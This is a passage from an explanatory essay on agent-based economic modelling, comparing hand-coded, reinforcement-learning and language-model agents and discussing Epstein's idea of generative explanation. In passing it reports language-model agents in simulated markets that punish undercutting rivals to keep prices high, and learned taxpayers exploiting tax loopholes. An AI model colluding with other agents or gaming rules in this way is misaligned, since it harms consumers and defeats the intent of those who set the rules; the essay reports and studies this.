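Epstein argues that explaining how a social pattern emerged requires showing how a population of separate agents, each dealing with those nearby, could have produced it. Proving that a price is an equilibrium explains why it would last, since nobody would want to change what they buy or sell at that price, but not how traders would reach it. Gintis showed one way they could, using traders with private prices in an economy where the auctioneer's prices only circled the equilibrium.

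Epstein compares such a demonstration to a logical deduction, since the outcome follows strictly from the program, its starting conditions and its random numbers. The demonstration doesn't always need a computer. In the 2006 version of the essay, Epstein notes that the economist Thomas Schelling ran his early segregation experiments without one.

The main difficulty is that different rules can produce the same pattern. Sugarscape's agents trade at the geometric mean of their valuations, Gintis's agents copy private prices, and Gjerstad and Shachat's sellers estimate which offers buyers will accept. Average prices approach equilibrium in all three models, but a real market need not work like any of them. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* that even one set of rules may fit the same data with many different settings.

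Epstein's motto makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining it, but not sufficient. When there are several candidate explanations, he argues, researchers should find out which best describes how individuals behave, for instance in a psychology laboratory. For the three price models, they could test whether human traders copy the prices of more successful neighbours or respond to the offers that others have accepted. In 1999 Epstein thought that most social sciences would be lucky to have too many candidates, but there are now several for price formation, at least.

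A simulation can also be informative when it fails to reproduce a pattern. Epstein describes the Artificial Anasazi project, which simulated a valley in Arizona from the year 800 to 1300, when its real inhabitants disappeared. The modellers reconstructed the valley's climate and water, placed simulated households where real ones had lived, and gave them rules for farming and moving house. The simulated population crashed around 1300, as the real one had, but some households remained. One interpretation is that institutions or culture, as well as the environment, played a part in everyone leaving.

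But a failure like this does not show which part of the model is wrong. The simulation generally overestimated the population, so an error in the farming rules might also explain why some households stayed. In his 2006 notes, Epstein calls this the Duhem problem, after the philosopher Pierre Duhem. An experiment tests several assumptions together, so a wrong result means only that at least one of them is false.

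### What if nobody can state the rule?

Epstein had in mind agents that follow simple rules. A trained network also has a rule, in the sense that its weights determine how likely the agent is to take each action. But nobody can state that rule in a sentence, so it is unclear whether a pattern grown by such agents counts as an explanation.

The trained networks themselves explain very little about barter. They meet Epstein's formal condition for a candidate explanation, since agents with those particular weights produce barter. But a reader could not use the weights to predict what would happen if there were more trees, or compare them with how a person decides what to offer.

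A better candidate for the explanation is the set-up in which the agents learned. In Fruit Market, farmers have opposite skills and tastes, suffer if they don't eat, and can swap fruit by making matching offers, so they come to barter as each tries to earn more reward. People can understand and test this explanation, and unlike Sugarscape's, it accounts for where the trading behaviour came from. Johanson and colleagues similarly argue that what matters in such a system is spread across the agent, the population, the environment and the training process.

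Epstein's test at the level of individuals is harder to apply here, because people did not discover barter by living through 800,000 short lives, starting from random behaviour. Fruit Market may therefore resemble Epstein's computer-drawn fern, which ends up with the right shape but grows in the wrong order. For example, hunger helps the agents discover trade, but this could be true of barter in general or only of this kind of learning. To find out, researchers would have to test whether it also holds for other kinds of learner, including people.

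Modellers may also have reason to leave the decision rule unspecified. *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models* (2020) argues that researchers often can't identify how real people make decisions. With reinforcement learning, a modeller can specify agents' goals without claiming to know how they decide. A hand-coded rule is easier to read, but that doesn't make a guessed rule more accurate.

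Researchers can also learn what a network does by testing its responses. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) does this with language-model agents that received further reinforcement learning in simulated markets. Prices might stay high because agents punish anyone who undercuts them, or because they have learned to keep prices high for some other reason. To tell which, the researchers copy a market, force one agent to deviate in the copy, and use the same random numbers in both versions, so any difference in how the rivals respond must come from the deviation. They found that some agents enforced high prices and others were merely deterred from cutting them, although the market outcomes could look the same.

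Different learned behaviours can produce the same prices, so the problem of rival explanations arises again. The experiment distinguishes between these behaviours without anyone having to interpret the network. Garbus and Pollack did something similar when they took control of one trading partner and made it cheat.

### Different agents in the same economy

The most direct way to compare types of agent is to put them in the same economy. Dizaji's 2024 paper *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* was an early attempt. It simulated similar worlds with reinforcement learning and with language models, under three systems of government ranging from individualist to collectivist. With reinforcement learning, agents built the most relative to trading under the middle system, in which the government carries out the agents' votes. With language models, they seemed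 to build the most under the collectivist system if the program running the world aimed for equality, and under the individualist system if it aimed for productivity.

The results therefore agree only in part, and the two worlds differed in more than their agents. In the language-model version, another language model, called the game master, decided the outcome of each action. Dizaji says the main findings need further evaluation.

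Brusatin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in an existing hand-coded economy of 1,000 workers, 100 firms that make consumer goods and 20 that make machinery. They replaced between one and 20 of the consumer-goods firms with learners. A hand-coded consumer-goods firm raises its price if it has sold out and charges less than average, and lowers its price if it has unsold goods and charges the average or more. Otherwise, it changes how much it plans to produce. The learners observe the same two things, their sales and the average price, but they adjust price and output to maximise profit.

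The learners found three strategies:

- When each consumer compared only two firms, a single learner produced little and charged very high prices.
- When consumers compared more firms, it undercut the hand-coded firms and sold much more.
- When three or more learners shared one table of experience and consumers compared five firms, they charged about the market price.

Learners with separate tables divided into groups. With 20 learners, all three strategies were in use at once, and the learners' average profit was higher than when they shared a table. Adding learners always raised the economy's total output compared with the original model, but it made output steadier only when the learners charged the market price, because undercutting pushed some hand-coded firms into bankruptcy.

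This experiment is a useful test of a hand-coded model because it shows that the original economy's behaviour depended partly on no firm taking advantage of the others' predictable rule. The learners aren't necessarily more realistic. Brusatin and colleagues call them "fully rational", but the learners choose from a rough table and see only part of the economy. They have also trained through half a million periods, far more experience than any real firm could have.

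Language-model agents have since competed against hand-coded ones in several settings. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), most language models earned more and won more work than two fixed strategies. GPT-OSS-120B won jobs by bidding low, while Gemini-2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training to improve its reputation.

More activity does not always mean a better outcome. *BLAST* (2026) compared language-model traders with formula-based ones in simulated markets for radio frequencies:

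| Type of sale | Trades: language model | Trades: formula | Which was more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid | 84 | 25 | Formula |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | 54 | 22 | Language model (64.9% against 55.4%) |

In another scenario, the two types were equally efficient in the first kind of auction, and the formula was slightly better in the second. Neither type of agent was better overall.

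*Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) compares three types of agent by how closely their simulations match real economic activity. Its language-model system scored 81.5% for reproducing volatility and identified over 70% of yearly turning points. Reinforcement learning scored lower, and random rules scored close to zero. This is a weak test of hand-coded models, because few modellers would expect random rules to reproduce an economy's turning points. The language model may also have had an unfair advantage if its training data described the period it was simulating.

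### Fitting hand-coded rules to data

Modellers can also use the mathematics of neural networks while keeping their rules readable. A hand-coded model has settings, such as how fast sugar grows back or how much a typical agent eats. To find values that match real data, modellers have usually run the model many times with slightly different settings.

Quera-Bofarull and colleagues use automatic differentiation, the technique used to calculate how a neural network's numbers should be adjusted during training. In a simulation, it estimates from a single run how much each result would change if each setting changed slightly. They apply it to the sugar-only version of Sugarscape, Axtell's model of how firms form, and a model of an epidemic.

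Agents' all-or-nothing choices make this difficult. If one site has 3 units of sugar and another has 2.9, an agent goes to the first. Adding 0.05 units to the second changes nothing, but adding 0.15 sends the agent there. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues therefore modify the models so that the calculation still works with such choices, and check the results against ordinary repeated runs. The estimates can become unreliable when a model behaves very differently from what population averages would predict. That may be a problem for trading economies, where the outcome can depend heavily on which two agents meet.

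They use the estimates to find a range of plausible settings rather than a single one that fits. This helps with the problem of rival explanations because it shows how much the data leave undecided. Their method needed less computing than equivalent methods that did not use the estimates. But it adjusts only the numbers in a rule. Changing the growth rate or metabolism, for example, would not make a Sugarscape agent buy goods to resell, because its trading rule forbids this.

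### When is each kind of agent the better choice?

Hand-coded agents are better for studying the consequences of a known way of behaving. For example, a study of how a trading network affects prices is easier to interpret if traders behave the same way in every network. If the traders learned, a difference in prices could come from the network or from how well they had learned in it. Hand-coded rules are also better when experiments have shown how people behave in a situation, or when the study requires thousands of runs.

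Learned agents are more useful for finding out whether a behaviour would arise at all, or how agents would respond to untried incentives. The AI Economist's agents learned to shift income between tax years, and some of Fruit Market's farmers became merchants. A modeller could have coded either behaviour, but only after thinking of it. A government that tested a tax on hand-coded taxpayers would find only the loopholes its modellers already knew about.

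Language-model agents suit situations that depend on words, such as promises, reputations and negotiations with no fixed list of offers. They are also the natural choice for studying markets in which language models trade. Their odd habits are then part of what the researcher wants to study, because the simulated traders are not standing in for people.

A modeller can also use learned agents to improve hand-coded ones. The firms in Brusatin and colleagues' model learned pricing strategies simple enough to write as rules. A modeller could program firms to follow those rules, run the economy again and see whether output and bankruptcies change as they did with the learning firms. If so, the rules would be a candidate explanation that people could read and compare with real firms. Otherwise, the rules must have left out something the learning firms were doing.
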